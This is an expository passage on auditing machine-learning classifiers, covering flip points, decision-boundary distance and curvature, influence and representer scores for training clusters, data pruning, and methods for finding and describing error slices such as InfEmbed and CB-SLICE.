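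To describe a whole group, one subtracts each input from its flip point and stacks the resulting flip directions as the rows of a matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the combinations of features along which these directions vary most. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, also rank the features with a pivoted QR decomposition, which at each step picks the feature with the most change left unexplained by those already picked.

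Standard PCA first subtracts the average, which removes any change that all the members share. For the flip directions (1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), the principal components would include only the second feature, although every member crosses the boundary mainly by changing the first. An auditor should therefore report the average flip direction along with the principal components.

### Audits of credit and income models

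Yousefzadeh and O'Leary audited three networks trained on public data about people. The first rated 10,459 credit histories from FICO as good or bad risks. When it used all 23 features, the three that most influenced whether its prediction flipped were almost determined by the others. A network trained without those three had 72.90% test accuracy, up from 70.79%, and the average age of a person's accounts became the most influential feature. The gain is only weak evidence that removing the features improves accuracy, because it compares two single models on about 2,100 test cases.

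The second network predicted whether credit card clients would default, with an accuracy of 81.8%. It predicted default for a woman whose current bill was $3,913. If only that bill changed, it would have to fall to −$2,310,000 to flip the prediction. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary argue that someone with no bill can't default, and that the network had not learned this because the training data contained no such examples. Cluster scores can't reveal that such examples are missing.

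The third network used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For a 25-year-old Black man who had left school after 11th grade, it gave a probability of 0.9989 that he earned less. Changing his race moved that probability by no more than 0.0007, but race did affect how far he was from the decision boundary. The probability was too close to 1 to show this. When the researchers kept his education fixed and searched for the closest flip point, they found it at age 41.9 with his race unchanged and at 32.4 with his race changed to Asian.

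At the group level, the audit compared people with their closest flip points. Among people born in Mexico, the closest flip point was male for 40% of the women and female for less than 1% of the men.

Flip points can also serve as new training data. If a flip point gets the same label as the original input, retraining tends to push the boundary away from that input. To test this, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary removed 70% of the clients under 35 from the credit card training data, which made age the third most influential feature. They then added flip points for clients whose predicted default would change if they were older, or whose predicted non-default would change if they were younger. After retraining, age ranked 11th and test accuracy rose from 80.83% to 80.9%.

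*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* used the same method to make an income model less sensitive to whether someone was born in Mexico. Before retraining, the feature for birth in Mexico had a large value in the first principal component of the flip directions. After retraining, it appeared in none of the first ten components, and accuracy was almost unchanged.

Each experiment describes one new model, so some of the change could be due to the random seed. The repair was also judged by flip directions, the same measure used to design it. A stronger test would compare error rates for young clients, or for people born in Mexico, before and after the repair.

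### Distances and curvature in image classifiers

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many directions from an image lead to a nearby boundary. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, and proceeded as follows for each image:

1. Search for the shortest change to the image that makes the network misclassify it, keeping every pixel value valid.
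2. Search for the shortest such change at right angles to all those already found, and repeat until there are 50.
3. Choose 100 random combinations of these directions and locate the boundary along each one by bisection.

They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, whose training data included images altered to cause misclassification. The table, calculated from the accuracies they report, shows how many of the 100 images were farther than a given distance from the decision boundary.

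| Distance | Ordinary, closest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

These distances are tiny for an ordinary network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so a change of length 0.1, spread evenly, alters each value by less than half a step on the 256-level brightness scale. Even along the tenth direction, the boundary lies within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images.

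The distance also grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. They conclude that the boundary is close throughout a large region around an image, not just at a few sharp spikes. They had to leave out the random directions in which the boundary lay outside the range of valid images. For the ordinary network, this could be more than half of the random directions.

They also measured the boundary's curvature, or how quickly it bends away from a flat surface. At each boundary point, the curvature has one value, positive or negative, for every independent direction along the surface. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant. In ordinary networks, the average curvature close to an image tended to be negative, meaning the boundary bowed outward. The curvature was much stronger in the directions they had searched for than in random ones, so an auditor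 who measured only random directions would underestimate it.

The linear formula can be inaccurate even when the boundary is flat, because the scores can curve between the cluster and the boundary. In the earlier example with probabilities, the boundary is flat, but the estimate is almost seven times too large.

The training method affected the distances much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16 had very similar distances. After adversarial training, the larger network had somewhat greater distances than the smaller one, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The comparison covers only two architectures, with one seed for each CIFAR-10 network. Repeating the distance measurements on MNIST with five seeds gave consistent results.

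An auditor therefore can't use the same threshold for nearness on every model. With a threshold of 0.25, 98 of the 100 images would count as near the ordinary network's boundary, but only 12 would count as near the adversarially trained network's. An auditor should compare a cluster's distance from the boundary with that of other data, measured on the same model.

### The choice of space

Which clusters count as near also depends on which changes to an input the auditor allows and how much each one counts. In the income data, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary scaled the features so that a year of age counted as 1 unit and a year of education as 5. Changing someone's native country switches one yes-or-no feature off and another on, a distance of √2, or about 1.4, which is less than a third of a year of education. This probably helps explain why flip points often had a different country. They call their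 scaling illustrative and recommend that people who know the data choose the metric.

One option for measured quantities is to divide each feature by its measurement error. A distance below 1 then means that errors of ordinary size could change the model's answer.

For images, the shortest path to the boundary may involve changes that no real picture would show, such as changes to the black border around a handwritten digit. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) therefore searches only along the few directions in which the training data vary most. In the linear formula, the gap is then divided by the length of the part of the gradient that lies in those directions.

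This can reverse the order of two clusters. In the following example, typical members of both have a gap of 2, but the gap responds differently to changes in the border and in the pen strokes.

| Cluster | Rate for border pixels | Rate for stroke pixels | Distance, all pixels | Distance, stroke pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |

Cluster A is closer to the boundary if any pixel can change, but much farther away if only the strokes can.

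Mouton and colleagues tested their measure on 550 trained image classifiers, in eight sets. Within each set, they ranked the models by average boundary distance and by test accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.24 for ordinary distance and 0.66 for the restricted version, which searched only 3 to 8 directions. Distance in the first hidden layer averaged 0.51 and did better than the restricted version on two of the eight sets. These results support measuring distance along directions in which real data vary. But the test compared whole models, so it does not show which space is best for comparing clusters within one model.

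The auditor can also measure distance to the boundary in the space of the model's internal representations. If the last layer is linear, the distance from a representation to the nearest point where classes i and j tie is exactly the gap between their logits divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the layer's weights for the two classes. With only two classes, the divisor is the same for every input, so this distance ranks inputs exactly as the logit gap does and adds no information. A nearby point in representation space also may not correspond to any possible input.

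The scale of distances at earlier layers is arbitrary. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out that the rescaling of ReLU networks described above changes all these distances, and therefore normalises them. Mouton and colleagues also normalise them, dividing by the total variance of the layer's features. Text can't change by small continuous amounts, so an auditor of a language model has to measure distances in its internal activations.

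An auditor worried about noisy measurements should compute distance in the input features, and one who wants to know what kind of content is ambiguous to the model should compute it in a learned representation. If a cluster is near the boundary in one space and far from it in the other, the auditor should report both results.

### Summarising a cluster's distances

Suppose a cluster has five members, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 5 and 5.5 from the boundary. The mean is 2.2, which makes the cluster look fairly remote even though no member is near that distance. The median is 0.2, which doesn't reflect the two distant members. Reporting the whole distribution and the share of members below a threshold, here 60% below 0.5, is more informative.

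Any single threshold is arbitrary, so *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) plots the share of each group that lies farther than τ from the boundary, for a range of distances τ. For the five members, this share is 80% at τ = 0.15, 40% at τ = 1 and 20% at τ = 5.2. In the paper's toy example, the curve falls much faster for one class than for the other two, although the classifier is about equally accurate on all three.

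*How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) calls it robustness bias when part of a dataset lies significantly closer to or farther from the decision boundary than the rest. An auditor can check a cluster for this, preferably by comparing it with random groups of the same size and label mix.

The auditor should report the share of misclassified members in a cluster and summarise the distances on each side of the boundary separately. If misclassified members are given negative distances because they are on the wrong side, an average over the whole cluster is misleading. For example, if half the members have a distance of 2 and half have a distance of −2, the mean is 0, although no member is near the boundary.

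Measuring a sample of each cluster is usually enough. If 60% of a cluster's members lie near the decision boundary, a sample of 20 estimates that share with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and a sample of 100 with about 5. At one second per search, measuring 100 members from each of 20 clusters takes a little over half an hour.

The training examples in a cluster may lie farther from the boundary than new examples of the same kind, because the model was fitted to them. In the tumour data the difference was small, with average distances of 0.106 for correctly classified training cases and 0.103 for correctly classified test cases. An auditor can check for this difference by assigning held-out examples to the nearest cluster and measuring their distances from the boundary.

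Distances also don't show whether the boundary runs between a cluster's members. One can check this by testing whether the model's classification changes along the straight line between two members. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did this for every pair of correctly classified ships in their test set, and 89% of the lines stayed within the ship class.

### Testing for a plateau

A cluster can be far from the boundary without being on a plateau. To test for a plateau, the auditor changes the inputs by a fixed amount and records how much the output changes. The next table shows four inputs to a two-class model, each changed by 0.1 in the direction that closes the gap between the two logits fastest. The values are calculated by treating the logits as linear over that distance.

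| Input | Gap | Rate at which the gap closes | Distance | Change in the gap | Change in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Q | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| R | 60 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | almost 0 |
| S | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

R is the farthest from the boundary, and its probability barely changes nearby, but its logits change as quickly as P's. S is close to the boundary, yet its probability also barely changes, because the model gives both classes a probability of about one half throughout the area. The auditor therefore has to measure flatness separately from distance and state whether the test used probabilities or logits.

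The direction of the change matters a great deal. In an input with n values, a random change typically alters a linear score by only about 1/√n as much as the worst change of the same length. For a CIFAR-10 image this is about 1/55, so with random changes alone, almost any image can seem to be on a plateau. A reasonable procedure, which the auditor should adapt to the model, is the following:

1. Choose a few sizes of change, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 times the median boundary distance of all the data.
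2. For each sampled member, apply several random changes of each size, and one that an optimiser has chosen to alter the output as much as possible.
3. Record the changes in the logit gap and in the probability.
4. Compare their distribution with that of random groups from the same model.

Testing changes of several sizes matters because, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary note, a network's output can be constant over vast areas and very volatile elsewhere. In the example where the gap stays at 3 for the first 0.2 units, a change of 0.1 shows only a plateau, but a change of 0.3 reaches the boundary. An auditor who finds a plateau should also search for its edge and report how far away it is.

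## How clusters near the boundary differ from clusters on plateaus

A cluster on a plateau can matter more than any other, although many researchers expect the most influential training data to lie near the decision boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary write that correctly classified examples far from the boundary have little influence on where it runs. Active learning, in which developers choose the next examples to label, often relies on the same idea and picks those closest to the current boundary. This idea is well supported for single examples in simple models, but much less so for whole clusters.

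### Influence and distance in a linear model

Cui gives the most precise account of the link. The model is linear and has a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. The inputs are random vectors of d independent Gaussian numbers, and a fixed true direction determines their labels. The number of examples n and the number of features d are both large. In the simulations, d is 3,000 or 4,000 and n is twice that. The influence of example i is

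n‖ŵ − ŵ₍ᵢ₎‖²,

where ŵ stands for the weights after training on all the data and ŵ₍ᵢ₎ for the weights after training without example i. It measures how far the weights move, so it has no sign and doesn't depend on a target.

The proof shows that each example's influence is approximately the squared slope of its loss times a constant shared by all examples. With the logistic loss, the slope has size σ(−m), where m is the example's margin in the trained model. The table leaves out the constant.

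| Size of the margin | Squared slope if correctly classified | Squared slope if misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.964 |

Cui then examines how an example's influence depends on its distance from the decision boundary of the model trained without it. On average, influence falls as distance grows. But at any distance, the examples split into a large group with low influence and a small group with high influence, and the gap in influence between the groups widens as distance increases. The misclassified examples have the highest influence.

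The average falls because mistakes become rarer farther from the boundary. By the table's measure, examples with a margin of size 2 average 0.052 if 5% of them are misclassified, well below the 0.25 on the boundary. Their average exceeds 0.25 if more than about 31% are misclassified, which could easily happen in a cluster with many wrong labels. The theorem assumes labels without noise, and Cui offers only a conjecture for noisy labels.

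Measuring distance on the model trained without the example matters because in high dimensions an example can change its own margin a lot. In this setting, the margin after training on an example is the margin without it plus c·σ(−m), where m is the new margin and c depends on the model. If c is 3, training on an example raises its margin from −1 to 0.29. An auditor who looks only at the trained model would see a correctly classified example near the boundary, and would miss that a model trained on the rest of the data misclassifies it.

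Cui tested whether the pattern holds for real data on two tasks, telling odd from even MNIST digits and diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. A small network, trained on separate data, turned each image into a representation. A logistic regression then learned the task from 500 of these representations. Cui added one artificial point at a time to the 500, labelled it with a better classifier trained on more data, and recorded the change in test error. The map of influential positions looked similar to the one for Gaussian data.

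This check is qualitative and adds artificial points instead of removing real ones. The step from the theorem to the effect of distance is also partly heuristic, and the theory covers only convex losses and single examples. Cui describes removing groups as an open problem and expects correlations within a group to make it hard to analyse.

The assumption that gives every example the same constant also fails for clusters in real data. Gaussian inputs spread evenly over all directions, so no example is the only one in its direction. In real data, a rare feature may occur in only a few examples. The rest of the data then barely constrain its weight, so removing one of these examples can change the weights a lot even if the slope of its loss is small.

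### Evidence from trained networks

Nobody appears to have tested on a large scale whether the clusters with the most impact lie near the boundary. In the closest experiment, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ordered 30,000 MNIST images by their distance from one network's boundary and trained new networks on subsets. Training on the 9,463 images within a distance of 0.75 gave 97.9% test accuracy, compared with 97.98% for the original network. Random subsets of that size averaged 96.2% over 50 trials, and the most distant images gave 90.6%. The three kinds of subset ranked the same way at other distance thresholds.

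Training on the images nearest the boundary beat training on random ones by 1.7 percentage points, while training on the farthest did 5.6 points worse than random. This is stronger evidence that easy images alone make a poor training set than that borderline images are especially valuable. An uneven mix of digits among the farthest images could also explain part of their poor result. The experiment also differs from an audit because it groups images by distance instead of content, and trains on one group alone instead of removing it.

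Misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary, so it is hard to tell whether a cluster there has a high impact because of its position or because the model misclassifies its images. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* also reports that, in ordinary training, the boundary keeps moving closer to the images even after the error rates are low, so distances from different stages of training are not comparable.

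An auditor can test the link on the model being audited by checking whether clusters with a larger share of members near the boundary also have larger impacts. The auditor has to measure these impacts by retraining, because influence estimates would tend to be higher near the boundary even if the true impacts were not. The estimates contain the gradient factor, which shrinks as the margin grows. With 20 clusters, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. The clusters should also be similar in size and in their share of mistakes, since differences in either could produce a correlation.

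### The pull of one example and of a cluster

The gradient factor describes one example, but a cluster's effect on the weights also depends on how many members it has and whether their gradients point in the same direction. The simplest case is a logistic regression in which all members have the same label and the same input vector of length 1. The size of their summed gradients is then the number of members times σ(−m).

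| Cluster | Margin | Pull per example | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 borderline examples | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 examples on a plateau | 4 | 0.018 | 0.90 |
| 3 misclassified examples | −4 | 0.982 | 2.95 |

Together, the three misclassified examples pull more than three times as hard as the fifty on the plateau. Koh and Liang note that outliers can dominate a model's parameters for the same reason. But a large enough cluster can make up for a large margin. Matching the pull of the ten borderline examples takes 278 examples at margin 4 and about 15,000 at margin 8.

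Clusters near the boundary often have mixed labels, and examples with opposite labels cancel much of each other's pull. If five of the ten borderline examples had the opposite label, the total pull would be 0.

A cluster with a small total pull can still have a large impact. At the end of training the slopes add up to zero, so the rest of the data and the penalty together exactly balance the cluster's pull. The fifty examples may therefore have a weak pull because they contribute little, or because little opposes them.

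### Fifty examples that support a plateau

Suppose fifty identical examples with a positive label are the only training data with a certain feature. The weight w on this feature then minimises

50·log(1 + e^(−w)) + (0.2248/2)w².

The first term is the summed logistic loss and the second is the penalty. The solution is w = 4, where the fifty examples' total pull of 0.90 equals the penalty's opposing pull of 0.2248 × 4 = 0.90. The model then gives a new example with this feature a probability of 0.982 of being positive. The example lies on a plateau, since lowering the feature's value from 1 to 0.9 lowers the probability only to 0.973.

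If the auditor removes all fifty, only the penalty is left, and the weight falls to zero.

| Method | Weight after the removal | Probability of the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 3.19 | 0.960 |
| Newton step | 0 | 0.5 |
| Retraining | 0 | 0.5 |

The first-order estimate divides the pull of 0.90 by the curvature of 1.11, which gives a step of 0.81. But 0.88 of that curvature comes from the fifty examples themselves and disappears when they are removed. The Newton step divides by the remaining 0.22 and gives the right answer. The first-order estimate also treats the test loss as linear. It predicts that the loss on a new example will rise by 0.015, when it actually rises by 0.675, 46 times as much.

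The first-order estimate is accurate for any single example. Removing one of the fifty lowers the weight by 0.016, as the formula predicts. But the first removals matter much less than the last ones.

| Examples left | Weight, first-order estimate | Weight after retraining | Probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.982 |
| 25 | 3.59 | 3.44 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 3.35 | 2.73 | 0.939 |
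| 5 | 3.27 | 2.21 | 0.901 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 1.11 | 0.751 |
| 0 | 3.19 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the partition is too fine, retraining also fails to reveal the effect. If the auditor splits the fifty examples into two clusters of 25, removing either one lowers the probability only from 0.982 to 0.969.

If the training data contain fifty more copies of the example in another cluster, the weight is 4.57 and the probability is 0.990. When the auditor removes one of the two clusters, the first-order estimate of the new probability is 0.985 and retraining gives 0.982, so this cluster is redundant. The estimated fall is small in both cases, at 0.022 for the cluster that stands alone and 0.005 for the one with copies elsewhere. The true falls are 0.482 and 0.008. A low influence estimate on a plateau can therefore mean either that other data would make up for the cluster's removal or that the cluster is all that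 supports the model's answer in that region.

In a small model, the auditor can tell these cases apart by calculating how much of the curvature in the cluster's direction comes from the cluster itself. The cluster's share is 80% when the fifty examples have no copies elsewhere and 41% when they do. For a large network, a rough substitute is to search the other clusters for examples with similar representations and the same label. If there are hardly any, the auditor should retrain without the cluster, however low its estimate.

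The density of the data therefore matters as well as the margin. Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023), in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, similarly say that single isolated examples in sparse areas typically cause significant changes in the parameters and the boundary, while single examples in dense clusters cause only modest ones. This description is informal, and their formal definition of an example that the model has to memorise depends only on the estimated size of the parameter change. The distinction also doesn't carry over to whole clusters. Removing one of the fifty examples does so little because they are as dense as a cluster can be, but removing them all leaves the region empty.

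### Representer points

A cluster's effect is also hardest to detect on the model's most confident predictions. In logistic regression, the influence formula also contains the test example's gradient factor, so every training example's score shrinks as the test example's margin grows.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by explaining the logits instead of the loss. Their method applies to a network whose last layer is linear, with weights W and a penalty λ‖W‖². When training has converged, the slope of the average loss with respect to W must cancel the slope of the penalty. Solving this condition for W gives W as a sum over the training examples, and the logits for a test example become

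logits = Σ αᵢ (**f**ᵢᵀ**f**), with αᵢ = (**y**ᵢ − **p**ᵢ)/(2λn).

Here **f**ᵢ and **f** are the representations of training example i and of the test example, **y**ᵢ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and **p**ᵢ lists the predicted probabilities. Each term in the sum is a training example's representer value. It is large when the model's prediction for that example still differs substantially from its label and the two representations are similar. A positive value raises a class's logit and a negative value lowers it.

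To use the method on a network trained without the penalty, an auditor first refits the last layer with the penalty added, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the reconstructed outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals.

In a toy example, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network to separate two groups of points in two dimensions, with a wide gap between them. For a given test point, the influence functions were exactly zero for every training point. The representer values highlighted training points close to the boundary, and were positive for those in the test point's class and negative for those in the other.

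The influence scores were zero because the loss was flat. The exact zeros are probably due to rounding, since in 32-bit arithmetic a probability becomes exactly 1 at a margin of about 17. The same thing happened with real images, where every training image had exactly zero influence on more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

For the fifty examples that stand alone, each representer value is 0.018/0.2248 = 0.08, and they add up to 4, the whole logit. This correctly predicts that the logit falls to 0 when the auditor removes them. For the cluster with copies elsewhere, the values add up to 2.28, half of the logit of 4.57, but removing the cluster lowers the logit by only 0.57 because the remaining copies then contribute more. Representer values can therefore greatly exaggerate the impact of redundant data, while influence estimates can understate the impact of the only data supporting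 a region. If a cluster has a large representer total but a small influence estimate, the auditor can take this as a sign that the model needs to be retrained without the cluster to determine its effect.

Representer values can also help explain a group of similar mistakes. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those with the most negative values for the antelope class. Each showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. The researchers concluded that these labels had taught the network to suppress the antelope class, but they did not confirm this by retraining without the four images. The method also treats the representations as fixed, so it omits any effect of the training data on the earlier layers.

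### Hard and easy training data

Research on data pruning, which tries to train equally good models on less data, is also relevant here. It usually ranks examples by a score such as difficulty and discards part of the ranking. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) brought the idea wide attention with *Beyond neural scaling laws*. A model's error normally falls as a power of the amount of training data, so each further improvement needs far more data than the last. They showed that error can fall faster than this with a good enough ranking, both in theory and for image classifiers on three datasets, including ImageNet.

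A problem with two features shows why neither hard nor easy examples are always best. Only the first feature determines the class, and the classifier is a straight line through the origin, as far as possible from the training points. With one positive example at (0.1, 1) and one negative at (−0.1, −1), both close to the true boundary, the line is off by 84 degrees because the two points differ much more in the irrelevant second feature. Its accuracy is 53% on test points spread evenly in all directions. Two easier examples at (2, 1) and (−2, −1) reduce the error to 27 degrees and raise the accuracy to 85%.

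With more data, the hard examples become more informative. Adding a positive example at (0.1, −1) and a negative one at (−0.1, 1) to the hard pair rules out every line that is off by more than 6 degrees. Adding the corresponding examples to the easy pair, at (2, −1) and (−2, 1), still allows lines that are off by up to 63 degrees.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat analyse this choice mathematically in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025). In their theory, an imperfect judge selects training examples by difficulty, and in one version also by whether the label is correct. They derive the exact test error and show that a small selected set can beat the full data, depending on the amount and quality of the data. Experiments on ImageNet agreed with the predictions. According to the paper, the theory also explains why developers have reported success with contradictory selection rules when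 training language models to solve mathematical problems.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains, because performance then drops significantly. A score that ranks examples one at a time does not measure whether the selected set still covers every region. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* recommends training sets that include both examples near the likely boundaries and examples that cover the full range of the features. An auditor should likewise not advise developers to delete a cluster merely because its members are easy.

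### Reading location and impact together

The table lists what each combination of location and impact suggests. Near and far are relative to random groups from the same model. Impact is the size of the change after retraining, whether the cluster helped or harmed. A low influence estimate is much weaker evidence than a low impact measured by retraining, especially on a plateau.

| Location | Impact | Likely causes | Next check |
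|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | High | The cluster provides much of the evidence for where the boundary runs, or it contains wrong or conflicting labels. | Inspect the labels, then retrain with the misclassified members corrected or removed. |
| Near the boundary | Low | The effects of members with different labels cancel, similar clusters contain the same information, or the target doesn't depend on this part of the boundary. | Score members with different labels separately, then remove the cluster together with those most like it. |
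| Far from the boundary | High | The cluster is the only support for its region, is very large, or contains misclassified members from label errors or an under-represented group. | Look for similar data in other clusters, compare the impact with that of random groups of the same size, and inspect the misclassified members. |
| Far from the boundary | Low | Other data would replace the cluster, or the partition has split a region's only support into several clusters. | Merge the cluster with its nearest neighbours and retrain without all of them before treating any of the data as expendable. |

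## Finding and confirming weaknesses in a classifier

An auditor can use a cluster's impact and location to narrow down what might be wrong, but not to identify which test examples are affected or what to repair. A weakness usually appears as a slice, a group of test examples that have something in common and on which the model does unusually badly. The auditor has to find the slices, link them to training data and work out what is wrong with that data.

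### Grouping errors by their training causes

A model that detects hip fractures might fail in a new hospital both because it relies on traces left by the old hospital's scanner and because it was trained on too few patients of some kinds. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* that the errors in a useful slice should share one such cause, a property they call coherence.

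Their method, InfEmbed, defines the cause of an error by influence. For a test example z, let E(z) be the list of every training example's estimated influence on the loss for z. Two errors have the same cause if their lists are similar. These lists are as long as the training set, so InfEmbed replaces each one with a short vector. It approximates the inverse Hessian using a limited number of directions in parameter space, usually 100:

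H⁻¹ ≈ MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ.

The columns of M are the directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the curvature along each. The influence embedding of an example is then

μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The influence of a training example z′ on z is μ(z′)ᵀμ(z), apart from the factor 1/n. For two test examples a and b, the influences of z′ therefore differ by μ(z′)ᵀ(μ(a) − μ(b)), which can't be larger than |μ(z′)| times |μ(a) − μ(b)|. Squaring this and adding it up over the training set gives

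|E(a) − E(b)|² ≤ C |μ(a) − μ(b)|²,

where C is the sum of the squared lengths of the training embeddings. Test examples with similar embeddings thus have similar lists of influences, so clustering the embeddings tends to produce coherent slices. The argument concerns estimated influence, so the slices are only as good as the estimates.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every training and test example.
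2. Cluster the test embeddings with k-means.
3. Pick out the clusters of test examples with low accuracy. A variant, InfEmbed-Rule, keeps splitting clusters until it finds slices below a chosen accuracy and above a chosen size.
4. Add up the embeddings in each slice, and find the training examples whose embeddings have the most negative dot product with this sum. Wang and colleagues call them the slice's opponents, because removing them should reduce its loss the most.

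An auditor can score whole training clusters in the same way. A cluster's first-order influence on a slice's total loss is the dot product of the cluster's summed embeddings and the slice's summed embeddings, divided by n.

### InfEmbed on benchmarks and real data

The dcbench benchmark contains 1,235 models whose training data the designers altered to cause a known slice of errors. The table compares InfEmbed with Domino, the best earlier method on this benchmark. It shows what share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members belong to the known slice.

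| Data | Method | Rare class | Spurious correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical time series | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Medical time series | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

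InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. But on natural images, a third or more of the typical members came from outside the known slice, so a handful of members isn't enough to diagnose a slice. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses and the best competitor found 85%, but InfEmbed's false discovery rate was higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.07.

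Wang and colleagues also applied the method to an ImageNet classifier with 69% accuracy. It returned 25 slices containing 954 test images, on which the classifier's accuracy was 34.9%. One slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The strongest opponents they examined all showed a clock hand, which the model apparently mistakes for a snake.

In another case study, a BERT model that sorted news stories into four topics made 475 errors on 7,600 test stories. Nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3% contained about 438 of these errors. One slice held 45 business stories that the model had classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. Another held 139 stories, mostly labelled as science and technology, that the model had usually classified as business. Many were about technology companies, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels are wrong, in which case the test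 set needs correcting rather than the model.

The extremely low accuracies are partly due to the method. An embedding depends on the gradient, which is close to zero when the model is confident and right, so InfEmbed tends to separate errors from correct answers even when the inputs are alike. The slice of 45 stories therefore doesn't show that the model misclassifies every business story that names a country. To find out how often it does, the auditor can describe the slice in words and measure the error rate on all test examples that fit the description.

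### Describing slices by concepts

Such descriptions are easier to write for a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from the concepts alone. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use these concepts to find slices as well as to describe them:

1. Set each predicted concept to present or absent, measure how much the class prediction changes, and keep the concepts that matter most for the misclassified examples.
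2. Cluster the misclassified examples by their logits for these concepts.
3. Describe each slice by the concepts that most affect which slice an example belongs to.

The method was tested on four datasets with known slices, using models trained in two ways. It was the most precise method in seven of the eight settings and roughly matched the best in the eighth. The comparison did not include InfEmbed.

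The descriptions distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, the model gets a concept wrong. In a dataset of land birds and waterbirds, one slice contained land birds that the model had wrongly described as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The background seems a less likely cause, even though land birds usually appeared in front of land, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds over water.

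In other slices, the model identifies the concepts correctly, but they rarely appeared together in its training data. One model had to add two handwritten digits, and 90% of the training images with two 1s were red. The model recognised both digits in the images that weren't red, but it gave the correct sum, 2, less reliably than for the red ones.

CB-SLICE needs concept labels and a concept bottleneck model. If the audited model is an ordinary network, the auditor would have to train a second model, whose errors could have different causes from the original's. CB-SLICE also doesn't trace errors to particular training examples, so the auditor still has to score the training clusters against each slice.

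### A separate score for each class

A single impact score can hide that a cluster helps one class at another's expense. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates one influence score per class by adding up a training example's influence on the validation examples of that class. Removing an example should help every class if all its scores are negative, but should help some classes and hurt others if some scores are negative and others positive.

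A model can still have room to improve when every cluster's score is positive for one class and negative for another. Suppose one cluster scores 3 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another scores −1 for cats and 3 for dogs. Giving more weight to both clusters helps both classes. With two classes, no room for improvement is left when all the scores, plotted with one class on each axis, lie close to a single downward-sloping line through the origin, because any gain for one class then brings a proportionate loss for the other.

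Nahin and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with a logistic regression. They gave 70 of 600 training points the wrong label, and those points had negative scores for both classes. In a second dataset, all the labels were correct but no straight line could separate the classes. The scores fell roughly on a line, and points near the boundary and points that a straight line has to misclassify had the largest scores.

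They also tested the scores on real images and text. For each class, they removed the 10% of training examples with the highest or lowest scores and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes across classes had a rank correlation above 0.8. This result supports using class scores for groups, although groups chosen for their extreme scores are an easier test than the clusters in an audit.

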